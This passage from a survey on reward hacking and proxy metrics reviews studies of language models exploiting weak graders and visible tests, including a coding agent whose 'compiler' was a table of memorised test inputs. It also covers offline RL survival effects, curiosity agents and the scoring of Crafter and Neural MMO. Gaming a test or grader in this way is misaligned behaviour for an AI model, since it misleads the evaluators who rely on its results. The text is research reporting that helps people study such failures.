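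Size alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to exploit a proxy. *Countdown-Code* (2026), like the study by Pan and colleagues, keeps the true reward out of training and uses it only for evaluation. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on data that included some cheating. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never exploited the proxy, while the other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to. The paper attributes the difference to a combination of capacity, architecture and pretraining data.

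Other experiments found no effect of size, or the opposite effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes against a weak language-model grader and checked the grades with a panel of three stronger models. At all three sizes, the rate at which the weak grader wrongly gave credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, though the larger models got better scores from the panel. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited the reward less, but the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model with the improved reward and clean data.

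The clearest evidence that stronger models have smaller gaps between proxy and goal comes from programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, and could revise their code until it passed them. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test uses both in one query. The pass rate on the visible tests is the proxy, and the pass rate on the hidden tests stands in for the goal.

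Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, stronger models did much better than weaker ones, but even the strongest scored lower than on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores reached 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close it. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a table of memorised test inputs.

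Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" broadly, for any such gap. A weak model that can't make two features work together will show a gap even if it never looked for a loophole. An evaluator who sees only the visible tests will overrate the program either way, but the trend across models may mainly reflect that stronger models write better software.

The apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings may arise because more capability helps when competent behaviour can reach the top score, but hurts when an exploit scores higher than any competent behaviour. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes all the visible tests, so an agent that programs well enough has nothing to gain from cheating. In the traffic simulator, blocking the ramp gives a higher average speed than letting the car merge, so an agent that gets better at raising the proxy ends up blocking the ramp.

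By this reasoning, an achievement score with a fixed list of milestones is relatively safe as agents improve, because a good player can complete the whole list. Exploration distance is riskier, because no good forager travels as far as an agent that walks in a straight line. The risk with survival time depends on how long good players live. If they reach the episode's time limit, an agent can't outscore them by hiding, but it can if they sometimes die in fights or on expeditions.

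*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent language models on text games and found that, for most models and games, the hacking rate rose with task difficulty. *Countdown-Code* reports that models turned to exploitation when their true reward stopped improving. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on an old task but just as much on a new one that is hard for it.

Previous training makes current models harder to compare. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used models from late 2024 because later ones had usually gone through reinforcement learning already, which could hide or alter the behaviour under study. Size, general ability and earlier exposure to reward also tend to increase together in newer models.

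Optimising a proxy harder doesn't always lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a simpler form of optimisation, in which a model generates several answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In some runs the true reward fell or stayed flat as the number of answers grew, then rose suddenly when the number became large, so a researcher who stopped at the first fall would have missed the rise.

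### Survival in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try out actions itself. Each recorded step has a reward label, which the algorithm is supposed to use to find a better policy than the one that produced the data.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward labels with wrong ones. They set every reward to zero in one version, used random numbers between 0 and 1 in another, and reversed the sign of the true reward in the third, so that good steps looked bad. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms and measured them all on the true reward.

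One of the tasks is Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. At each step, the true reward is 1 for staying up, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The scores below are for an algorithm called ATAC, trained on recordings of a mediocre policy. Random actions would score about 0 and an expert about 100.

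| Policy | Score | Average steps before the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| The policy that produced the data | 44.3 | 457 |
| Direct imitation of the data | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 999 |
| ATAC, reversed reward | 91.5 | 998 |

The agents with meaningless or reversed rewards did better than those with the true reward and hardly ever fell. Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of the algorithm and the data.

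An offline algorithm can't test an action missing from its data, so most are pessimistic and assume that unfamiliar situations will turn out badly. A pessimistic agent tries to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible, whatever the reward labels are. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves roughly as if it were maximising the labelled reward while forbidden to leave the data.

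This rule leads to good behaviour only if staying within the data requires it. In the Hopper recordings, an episode stops when the robot falls, so the long episodes are those where it moved well, and the score is almost proportional to the length. A policy that keeps the robot in familiar situations for 1,000 steps has to hop properly. Direct imitation does worse because it also copies the moves that led to falls.

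The effect weakens or disappears when the recordings lack this pattern. In HalfCheetah, a running task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length can't distinguish good episodes from bad ones. ATAC, trained on a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings of that task, scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41.0 to 46.4 with the wrong ones.

Another set of Hopper recordings directly tests lifetime as a metric. The recordings come from many different policies, so they contain more than one way to stay upright. Li and colleagues trained a second pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, on them. The robot survived all 1,000 steps with both the true and the reversed reward, but it scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the reversed one. The lower score is about what the bonus for staying up is worth over 1,000 steps, so lifetime was the same for an expert and for a robot that was probably balancing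 and hardly moving forward.

The results with wrong rewards have two qualifications. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the Hopper data before training on wrong rewards, so that a fall would count as leaving the data. This gave the algorithm some information about the task. When they removed the falls but kept the true reward, ATAC scored 88.1, so the removal may account for part of the difference but probably not all of it. They also used the true score to choose each algorithm's settings, separately for each kind of wrong reward, although the agents never saw the true reward.

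The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the mediocre recordings of a two-legged walking task, CQL, a widely used offline method, scored 81.4 with the true reward but between 1 and 15 with wrong rewards.

An algorithm may score high on such a task only because it is cautious and caution nearly solves the task, so benchmark designers can't take a high score as proof that it can learn from rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training every algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. They measure how much the data help by dividing the best possible score by the difference between that score and the worst result with wrong rewards. If the best possible score is 100, this measure is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, for the mediocre Hopper recordings and about 1.7 for the mixed HalfCheetah recordings.

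Agents in Neural MMO and Crafter usually learn by acting, so they have no fixed dataset to stay within, but a similar control would still be informative. If an agent rewarded only for staying alive gets most of the benchmark's score, the benchmark mainly measures survival.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

In some Atari games, an agent can score well without being rewarded for the score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied how well an agent plays when it gets no reward from the game and only looks for novelty. They note that a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks.

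The agent contains a second network that predicts what will happen after each action. The reward is the prediction error, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. An outcome given a probability of 100% earns 0, and one given 1% earns about 4.6. As the network learns about a place, its predictions there improve, so the agent has to go elsewhere to keep earning rewards.

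Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that an episode had ended. Normally, death cuts off all further reward, so an agent that gets a positive reward at every step learns to stay alive, and any success might come from avoiding death rather than from curiosity. Without the signal, death only returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict what happened there.

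"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game's score only for evaluation. Depending on how the agent processed images, it beat a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games. An appendix gives slightly lower figures, 67% and 71%, for most of the training period. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

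Beating a random player takes little skill, but the results show that novelty and score often go together in these games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange this by putting new things where a successful player will find them. The relationship is therefore partly a property of commercial games, and may be weaker in an environment not designed to entertain. Even in Atari games, curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Hafner later also tested agents without reward in Crafter.

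Survival time can mislead in Pong. During training, the curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. It had learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the game software broke down.

Burda and colleagues used a maze to demonstrate a more basic weakness of prediction error. The maze had nine rooms, with a single reward in the last one. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, but agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

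A random channel stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. If there are eight equally likely channels, even a perfect predictor gives each one a probability of 1/8, so every switch earns a curiosity reward of −log(1/8), or about 2.1. A new corridor may earn more at first, but its reward falls towards zero as the agent learns to predict it. An agent can therefore earn more curiosity reward over time by standing in front of the television than by exploring the maze.

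The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. Burda and colleagues built the maze to illustrate this problem, which they hadn't seen in the ordinary games, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not that it is common.

An agent in Neural MMO can't increase its exploration distance by standing still, but this metric has a similar flaw. Both metrics reward something that usually accompanies discovery, and they keep rewarding it when the agent discovers nothing useful.

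### What an evaluator would have seen

In each of the cases below, an evaluator with access to the proxy alone would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

| Case | Proxy | Pressure | Effect on the goal | Likely conclusion from the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway junction | Average speed | Larger networks trained on the proxy | Commutes became longer | Larger networks manage traffic better |
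| Hopper with varied recordings | Lifetime | Pessimistic training, with reversed rewards | Score of 31 instead of 101 | Both agents are equally good |
| Maze with a television | Prediction error | Training on curiosity and a distant reward | Agents took far longer to learn the route | The agent is still finding new things |

The highway case is the most dangerous, because the worse policy scores higher on the proxy. In the Hopper case, all agents tie at the maximum lifetime of 1,000 steps, and a careful evaluator might notice this and look for another metric. In the maze, a curiosity reward that stays high for weeks might make an evaluator suspicious, but a very large maze would produce the same result.

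Watching a few episodes would expose all three failures. A second metric would help only if it measured what the first one misses. For Hopper, distance travelled would separate the expert from the robot standing still. On the highway, the total distance travelled by all the cars would add no information, because over a fixed time and number of cars it is average speed multiplied by a constant. The longest wait of any single car would reveal the problem.

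## How Crafter's composite achievement score behaves

Which agent ranks higher on Crafter depends partly on the formula for the composite score. Hafner published the 22 success rates along with the scores, so readers can apply other formulas to the same agents and see which rankings change.

### The achievements and the reward

To unlock all 22 achievements, a player must collect seven things (wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling and water), make six tools (a pickaxe and a sword each in wood, stone and iron), place four objects (a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant), eat a cow and a ripe plant, defeat a zombie and a skeleton, and wake up after sleeping.

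Some achievements depend on others. In the game's code, which Hafner (2021) released with the paper, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Making that pickaxe requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining stone requires a wooden one. An agent that mines a diamond has therefore already unlocked at least nine other achievements.

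Besides the +1 for each first unlock, the training reward adds or subtracts 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. A player starts with 9 health points and dies at 0. The health rewards over a life that ends in death add up to −0.9, however often the player loses and regains health. So two agents that unlock the same achievements and then die get the same return, whether they lived for 200 steps or 9,000.

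### The score formula

The success rate s_i is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i at least once. Training lasts 1 million steps, and the clumsy early episodes count as much as the later ones. The score is

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1.

The score is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the success rates instead of the rates themselves. Without the 1 added to each rate, a single achievement at 0% would make the whole score 0.

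For the same average success rate, a geometric mean is higher when the rates are more even across achievements. Suppose a specialist always unlocks the same 11 achievements and never the other 11, while a generalist unlocks each of the 22 in half of its episodes. Both average 11 achievements per episode, but the specialist scores about 9 (√101 − 1) and the generalist scores 50.

Differentiating the formula gives the value of one extra percentage point on achievement i:

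∂S/∂s_i = (1 + S) / (22(1 + s_i)).

With an ordinary average, an extra percentage point of success rate on any achievement would be worth 1/22, or about 0.045. With the composite score, it is worth more than that if s_i is below S, and less if s_i is above S. For an agent with S = 10, an extra point is worth 0.5 on an achievement at 0%, 0.05 at 9% and 0.0055 at 90%.

In Hafner's example of what the formula should reward, collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of 0% is a meaningful improvement, while collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% is not. At S = 10, the diamonds add 11 × (2^(1/22) − 1), or about 0.35, to the score, and the wood adds 11 × ((96/91)^(1/22) − 1), or about 0.03. An ordinary average would rise more for the wood (0.23) than for the diamonds (0.05).

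The main reason for this choice is that the score can account for difficulty without anyone estimating it in advance. In Neural MMO, by contrast, designers set the points for harder achievements by hand. The score can also separate agents with similar returns if one has explored more widely, and it suits agents that train without rewards. Such an agent may stop doing a task after a few successes and move on to another, so a return measured at the end of training would not reflect the earlier task.

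Return and score usually rise together, but Hafner warns that an agent with limited capacity may collect reward by mastering easy tasks and ignoring hard ones, which raises the score only slowly.

Another, less obvious weakness is that the formula infers difficulty from each agent's own record. An achievement counts as hard for an agent that rarely unlocks it, even if it is easy and the agent simply has no use for it.

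### Percentages and fractions

The added 1 makes the score depend on the units of s_i. If s_i is a percentage, the formula adds one percentage point to each rate, which is small except for rare achievements. If s_i is a fraction between 0 and 1, it adds the equivalent of 100 percentage points, which far outweighs the differences between rare achievements.

With success rates expressed as percentages, the diamond gain in Hafner's example counts about 13 times as much as the wood gain. If they are expressed as fractions instead, the diamond gain adds ln(1.01/1.00), or 0.010, to the sum of logarithms, and the wood gain adds ln(1.95/1.90), or 0.026. The wood gain then counts 2.6 times as much, the opposite of what Hafner intended.

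The paper specifies percentages, and Hafner's scoring script prints a warning if every rate it receives is 1 or less. A researcher who writes a new script from the formula alone could easily use fractions instead. The mistake would be noticeable because typical 2021 agents would score 18 or 19% instead of 4 or 5%, but it could also change the agents' ranking.

### Where score and return disagree

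The 2021 paper tested three agents that trained on the reward. PPO directly adjusts its policy to favour actions that led to higher returns. Rainbow estimates the future return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and trains inside it. Two more agents trained without reward. RND looks for unfamiliar images, and Plan2Explore looks for situations from which it expects to learn. The second-to-last row shows an agent that acts at random.

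| Player | Score (%) | Return | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 ± 1.2 | 9.0 ± 1.7 | 7.84 |
| PPO | 4.6 ± 0.3 | 4.2 ± 1.2 | 4.64 |
| Rainbow | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 1.3 | 5.17 |
| Plan2Explore | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 2.1 ± 1.5 | 2.08 |
| RND | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 1.3 | 1.90 |
| Random | 1.6 ± 0.0 | 2.1 ± 1.3 | 2.28 |
| Human experts | 50.5 ± 6.8 | 14.3 ± 2.3 | 13.90 |

The scores and returns are Hafner's. The last column is the sum of the 22 published success rates, divided by 100. The margins are standard deviations across ten runs per agent.

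PPO has a higher score than Rainbow but a lower return, and the same is true of RND compared with random play. Neither difference in return is very secure. With ten runs each, the gap of 0.8 between PPO and Rainbow is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and the gap of 1.4 between RND and random play is about 2.4 times. The gap in score between PPO and Rainbow is about 2.6 times its standard error, though rounding makes this imprecise.

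The score also covers all of training, while the return covers only the last 100,000 steps. An agent that improved late could therefore do well on return and badly on score, even without the effect of the score's formula.

The last column covers the same episodes as the score, which removes this difference. Rainbow still leads PPO, by 5.17 achievements to 4.64, and random play still leads RND, by 2.28 to 1.90. The reversals therefore come largely from how the formula weights the achievements.

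The published returns may also rest on very few episodes. The paper describes them as covering the episodes in the last 100,000 steps, but the printing script in Hafner's repository takes only the first of those episodes from each run. This would explain why the margins are so wide. It could also explain why the human return is 14.3, when 13.90 achievements minus 0.9 for dying would give about 13.0. A smaller discrepancy is that Rainbow's return is 5.0 in the paper but 6.0 on the scoreboard on PyPI's *Crafter* page.

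The individual success rates show where PPO gets its higher score. PPO collects stone in 3.0% of episodes and Rainbow in 0.2%, while Rainbow collects saplings in 97.4% and PPO in 66.7%. In the formula, PPO's lead of 2.8 percentage points on stone counts more than three times as much as Rainbow's lead of 31 percentage points on saplings. PPO also places a stone in 1.7% of episodes, which Rainbow never does. Without those placements, Rainbow would have scored slightly higher than PPO.

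Rainbow is much better than PPO at some things that matter for survival. It defeats a zombie in 39.6% of episodes, against 2.0% for PPO, and eats a cow in 26.1%, against 12.0%. PPO explores further into the tree of tools, and the formula favours it because Hafner wanted to reward wide exploration. An evaluator who wanted to reward different behaviour could reasonably prefer Rainbow.

Expressing success rates as fractions instead of percentages is enough to remove both reversals in ranking. With fractions, applying the formula to the average success rates gives 19.5% for Rainbow and 17.8% for PPO, and 8.5% for random play and 7.6% for RND.

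Return isn't clearly the better guide either. Random play unlocks more achievements per episode than RND only because it wakes up from sleep in 93.6% of episodes, compared with 7.8% for RND. Without that achievement, RND would lead by 1.82 achievements per episode to 1.34. RND probably avoids sleep because the game darkens the picture while the player sleeps, leaving little new to see.

### Milestones that experts skip

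Hafner also recorded 100 games by five human experts, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours. They unlocked all 22 achievements in five of the games, but on some achievements they did worse than weak agents.

| Achievement | Random | Rainbow | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake Up | 93.6% | 93.3% | 92.8% | 73.0% |
| Collect Sapling | 50.2% | 97.4% | 86.6% | 67.0% |
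| Place Plant | 44.6% | 94.2% | 84.4% | 24.0% |
| Eat Plant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

The rules for sleeping explain why random play unlocks Wake Up so often. In Hafner's code, a player starts with 9 energy points, the maximum, and loses one after about 31 steps awake. From then on, a single sleep action puts the player to sleep. The game then ignores any other action until the player's energy is full again, which takes about a dozen steps if only one point is missing. If the player loses no health in the meantime, it wakes up and unlocks the achievement. An agent that picks one of the 17 actions at random will usually choose to sleep soon after its energy first drops, so it often unlocks Wake Up within the first 70 steps.

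Human players have good reasons to put off sleeping. Their energy lasts for about 280 steps, and a zombie takes 7 health points from a sleeping player but only 2 from one who is awake. The experts failed to unlock Wake Up in 18 of the first 60 recorded games, all of which ended within 450 steps. In those 18 games, the players had probably died before sleep became urgent.

Hafner describes the Wake Up achievement as waking up safely after sleeping, which suggests finding shelter first. A random agent doesn't look for shelter, yet it does as well on Wake Up as DreamerV2. The achievement therefore can't separate the agents that trained on the reward from random play, but removing it would lower the random agent's score from 1.6 to about 1.1.

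Place Plant is also easy to unlock. The player starts on grass, and each attempt to collect from grass yields a sapling with probability 0.1. Placing the sapling on grass unlocks the achievement. An agent that trains on the reward can therefore earn two points near its starting position, one for collecting the sapling and one for placing it.

Getting food from the plant is much harder. The plant ripens only after more than 300 steps, counting only those when the player is within 17 cells. It disappears if a cow, zombie or skeleton stands next to it. A ripe plant restores 4 food points, while a cow restores 6 and is available immediately. An expert who wants food soon will usually hunt a cow instead of planting a sapling.

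In games where they planted something, the experts ate a plant about one time in three, DreamerV2 about one time in 800, and Rainbow almost never. Planting was often part of farming in the experts' games, but in the agents' games it was usually just a way to collect a point.

A low success rate on a milestone doesn't prove that a player is incapable of it, because the player may have had no reason to try, and a player that often succeeds may still be unable to use the result. It is more informative to check a milestone together with the one that gives it a purpose, such as planting a sapling together with eating the plant.

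### Comparing a later agent with the experts

The same problem affects claims that agents have overtaken humans at Crafter. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) introduced EMERALD, an agent that learns a detailed model of the game and practises inside that model. After 10 million training steps, EMERALD scored 58.1%, against 50.5% for the human experts.

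EMERALD placed a plant in 99.9% of episodes and ate one in 0.1%. It placed a furnace in 96.2%, against 32.0% for the experts. A furnace is useful only for making iron tools, and the experts rarely built one without going on to make them. The largest version of DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, placed a furnace in 96.0% of episodes and never made an iron tool. EMERALD also made a wooden sword in 98.8% of episodes, against 45.0% for the experts. A player who can make a stone sword doesn't need a wooden one, because only the strongest sword affects damage.

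If EMERALD had unlocked these three achievements only as often as the experts, its score would have been about 50%, roughly the same as theirs. Much of its lead therefore comes from achievements the experts often had no reason to reach. EMERALD was also better at defeating skeletons and making iron tools, so part of its lead is a real gain in ability. The experts were much better at the two achievements they found hardest, collecting a diamond (12.0% against 0.5%) and eating a plant (8.0% against 0.1%).

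The formula works as Hafner intended when EMERALD is compared with Δ-IRIS, an earlier agent that also learns a model of the game. EMERALD's return was only slightly higher, 16.8 against 16.1, but its score was 58.1% against 42.5%. Nearly all of this gap comes from the iron pickaxe and iron sword. EMERALD made each in about 42% of episodes, while Δ-IRIS made the sword in 1.6% and never made the pickaxe. Judged by return alone, EMERALD would have looked only slightly better, although it had learned a stage of the game that Δ-IRIS had barely reached.

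Burchi and Timofte also tested weaker versions of EMERALD. Two had the same return as Δ-IRIS, 16.1, but their achievement scores were 51.6% and 53.8%. All three agents beat the human return of 14.3, but only the two EMERALD versions beat the human score.

### What the score leaves out

The score doesn't show whether an agent can repeat an achievement within an episode. In one game of 2,777 steps, a human expert drank 141 times, ate 11 cows and defeated 7 zombies. An agent that did each of these once and then died would get the same credit for those three achievements. Some repetition affects the score indirectly, because an agent has to keep eating and drinking to live long enough for the harder achievements.

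Neither the score nor the return gives much credit for survival after the last achievement. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) provide recordings of expert agents that survived 7,887 steps on average, close to the limit of 10,000. They found that about half of the recorded actions did nothing, but they kept the longer pauses when training a new agent because waiting can be a way to shelter from monsters. An agent that waits in a shelter and one that stands in the open get the same score if they have unlocked the same achievements.

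*From Laws to Motivation* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent rewarded only for health as focusing on survival, and reports that it scored 0.9%. The paper's table lists 0 training steps for this agent, so the low score can't show what an agent learns from that reward.

Many skilled activities in Crafter have no achievement of their own. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, the agent dug tunnels, built bridges across lakes, used stones to block arrows, and closed itself inside caves at night. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them and ate the fruit. Building a bridge or shelter unlocks Place Stone, but so does putting a single stone on the grass. A farm can unlock Eat Plant, but the score doesn't record whether the farm provided a steady supply of food.

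The score also ignores how quickly an agent reaches a milestone within an episode and whether it can do so on request. The *CrafterDojo* agent C-VPT learned by imitating the expert recordings and scored 97.7%. Park and colleagues then used it to build an agent that follows written instructions. When told to get a diamond within 500 steps, starting with nothing, this agent succeeded in 1% of episodes, or 7% when a separate planner broke the task into steps. The tighter time limit and additional training make the comparison imperfect, but it shows that an agent built from one with a near-perfect score can still fail to reach a particular goal quickly.

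### Longer lives and fewer episodes

The budget fixes the number of training steps, so the number of episodes depends on how long the agent survives. Over 1 million steps, an agent that lives for 200 steps at a time completes 5,000 episodes, while one that always reaches the 10,000-step limit completes 100. If each agent unlocks an achievement in only one episode, its success rate for that achievement is 0.02% for the short-lived agent and 1% for the long-lived one. With a score of 10, the short-lived agent would gain about 0.01 from this single success, and the long-lived agent about 0.35.

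An agent that lives longer also has more chances to unlock achievements in each episode. Suppose two agents are equally good at finding diamonds, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance at every step. If one lives for 200 steps and the other for 1,000, their success rates are about 2.0% and 9.5%. Survival therefore affects the score even though no achievement rewards it directly.

An agent that learns to survive during training faces the opposite effect. Suppose its episodes last 100 steps during the first half of its training steps and 1,000 during the second half. It completes 5,000 short episodes and 500 long ones. If it unlocks a particular achievement in every long episode and in none of the short ones, its success rate for that achievement is only 9.1%. Averaging over training steps instead of episodes would give 50%.

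This makes sense if the aim is to measure how quickly an agent learns, which is why Hafner limited the budget. But it makes the score a poor measure of how well the agent plays at the end of training, because the same final policy can have very different scores depending on how many short episodes came before it.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, agents with enough training could unlock almost all the achievements. *CrafterDojo* uses Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of the game with the same 22 achievements. Its expert agents trained for 10 billion steps, 10,000 times the original budget, and scored 97.3%. They read the game state directly instead of using images. C-VPT matched that score using images, but it had learned from recordings of the experts playing.

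These results are not comparable with the original ones because the budget, the input and the success measure all differ. Results for DreamerV3 alone show how much the budget matters.

| Player | Training steps | Score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1 million | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| DreamerV3, largest version | 10 million | 39.6% | 15.4 |
| Δ-IRIS | 10 million | 42.5% | 16.1 |
| EMERALD | 10 million | 58.1% | 16.8 |
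| *CrafterDojo* experts | 10 billion | 97.3% | About 21.1 |
| Human experts | None | 50.5% | 14.3 |

The 1-million-step result comes from the scoreboard on PyPI, where the highest score for an agent that learned only by playing is 19.4%. Score and return also rank the next two agents differently. A version of PPO with a larger network has a higher score than DreamerV3 (15.6% against 14.5%) but a lower return (10.3 against 11.7), though the margins overlap in both cases.

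The 10-million-step results differ in more than the number of training steps. Burchi and Timofte measured success rates in 256 new episodes after training, so EMERALD's score leaves out early mistakes that the original rules would count. Part of the difference between DreamerV3's scores of 14.5% and 39.6% may therefore come from leaving out early episodes, and part from the larger network.

Other papers change the game. Chen and colleagues trained for 4 million steps and replaced the general "do" action with specific ones such as eating a cow or collecting iron, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 27. Their best agent with learned rewards scored 12.3%. The longer training should raise the score, but the extra actions may make exploration harder, so it is unclear how this agent would score under the original rules.

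Researchers also report different quantities, often as percentages. Park and colleagues give return as a percentage of 22, so the human return of 14.3 becomes 65.0%, which is easy to confuse with the human composite score of 50.5%. BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models, reports the share of achievements unlocked. The specialist that always unlocks the same 11 achievements has a share of 50%, a return of 10.1 (46% of 22) if it dies, and a composite score of 9%.

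Whether an agent has passed the human level can depend on whether return or score is used. Park and colleagues list a 2025 agent by Dedieu and colleagues with a return of 69.7%, above the human experts, and a score of 31.8%, well below them. The choice matters much less for agents near the top. If all success rates are close to 97%, an extra point on any of them adds about 1/22 of a point to the score, as in an ordinary average, so the formula no longer gives much extra weight to hard achievements. Two agents with nearly perfect scores may still differ greatly in what the 22 achievements don't measure.

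## Six metrics for the same Neural MMO agents

Crafter's score combines 22 success rates into one number. In 2021, Suarez and colleagues instead reported six metrics for each Neural MMO agent. When two of these metrics rank a pair of agents in opposite orders, at least one of them is a poor guide to which agent plays better.

### The agents and the columns

Small maps are 128 tiles square and hold up to 256 agents for 1,024 time steps, or ticks. Large maps are 1,024 tiles square and hold up to 1,024 agents for 8,192 ticks.

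The scripted foraging bot searches for the best nearby food and water and ignores what other agents do. The scripted combat bot uses the same foraging code and adds rules for fighting and fleeing. Both normally have an exploration routine that draws them towards the centre of the map. A third bot wanders at random over safe ground. There are two kinds of trained agent, one that can fight and one that can only forage. Both use a small neural network with memory, and their only reward is −1 for dying.

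| Agent | Lifetime | Achievement | Player kills | Equipment | Exploration distance | Foraging level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small maps** | | | | | | |
| Trained forager | 132.1 | 2.08 | 0 | 0 | 9.73 | 18.66 |
| Trained fighter | 51.9 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 5.09 | 13.58 |
| Scripted forager | 252.4 | 7.56 | 0 | 0 | 37.07 | 26.18 |
| Scripted forager, no exploration | 224.3 | 4.34 | 0 | 0 | 21.19 | 21.87 |
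| Scripted fighter | 76.5 | 3.45 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 14.81 | 16.15 |
| Scripted fighter, no exploration | 52.1 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 9.75 | 14.35 |
| Random wanderer | 28.6 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 | 11.49 |
| **Large maps** | | | | | | |
| Trained forager | 356.1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 10.20 | 18.02 |
| Trained fighter | 57.1 | 2.34 | 0.96 | 0 | 3.34 | 11.96 |
| Scripted forager | 3,224.3 | 28.97 | 0 | 0 | 136.88 | 47.83 |
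| Scripted fighter | 426.4 | 10.75 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 53.15 | 24.60 |

Lifetime is the average number of ticks an agent survives. Exploration distance is the average number of tiles from an agent's starting point, though it is unclear whether this is measured to the furthest point or the last one. Player kills is the average number of other agents an agent defeats. Equipment is the level of the armour an agent obtains by defeating computer-controlled characters. Foraging level is the average skill level for collecting resources. The random wanderer has a foraging level of 11.49 after surviving only 29 ticks, so the scale probably starts well above zero. Suarez and colleagues describe achievement only as "a holistic measure".

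An agent can improve on the equipment metric without deciding to wear armour. According to Neural MMO's version history, characters drop their armour when they die, and players automatically put on any piece better than their own. An agent may therefore gain its armour from another player.

### Where the columns disagree

On small maps, the trained forager beats the trained fighter on lifetime, exploration distance and foraging level, while the fighter beats the forager on achievement, kills and equipment. Each leads on three metrics, but two of the fighter's leads were certain in advance because an agent that cannot fight always scores zero on kills and equipment.

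For these agents, foraging level adds almost nothing to what lifetime already shows. The two metrics rank all seven small-map agents in the same order, and all four large-map agents too. An agent's foraging skills rise each time it gathers food or water, so a longer life usually means a higher level.

Seven agents make 21 pairs. The rank correlations below are calculated from the published averages.

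| Metrics compared | Pairs ranked in opposite orders | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime and foraging level | 0 of 21 | 1.00 |
| Lifetime and exploration distance | 2 of 21 | 0.89 |
| Achievement and exploration distance | 2 of 21 | 0.89 |
| Lifetime and achievement | 4 of 21 | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.75 between lifetime and achievement comes from the agents at the extremes. The two scripted foragers lead on both metrics, and the random wanderer is last on both. Among the other four agents, the correlation is −0.4. Lifetime separates very good foragers from the random wanderer, but among agents of middling ability, those that can't fight tend to score higher on it.

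By Skalse and colleagues' definition, lifetime and achievement are hackable relative to these agents, because replacing the trained fighter with the trained forager raises one and lowers the other. Some of the other reversals may be noise. For example, the trained fighter and the scripted fighter without exploration differ in lifetime by a quarter of a tick, and Suarez and colleagues give no margins of error.

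Comparing the bots with and without the exploration routine is cleaner because they are otherwise identical. Removing the routine from the scripted forager shortens its lifetime by 11%, but cuts its achievement score and exploration distance by 43% each. An evaluator looking only at lifetime would conclude that the routine hardly matters. But the achievement score may exaggerate the routine's importance, because some milestones reward exploration directly.

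The trained forager on large maps lives 356 ticks but gets only about 10 tiles from its start. Compared with the small-map forager, it lives 2.7 times as long, travels 5% further and has a slightly lower foraging level. The scripted forager on large maps lives nine times as long as the trained one and gets 137 tiles from its start.

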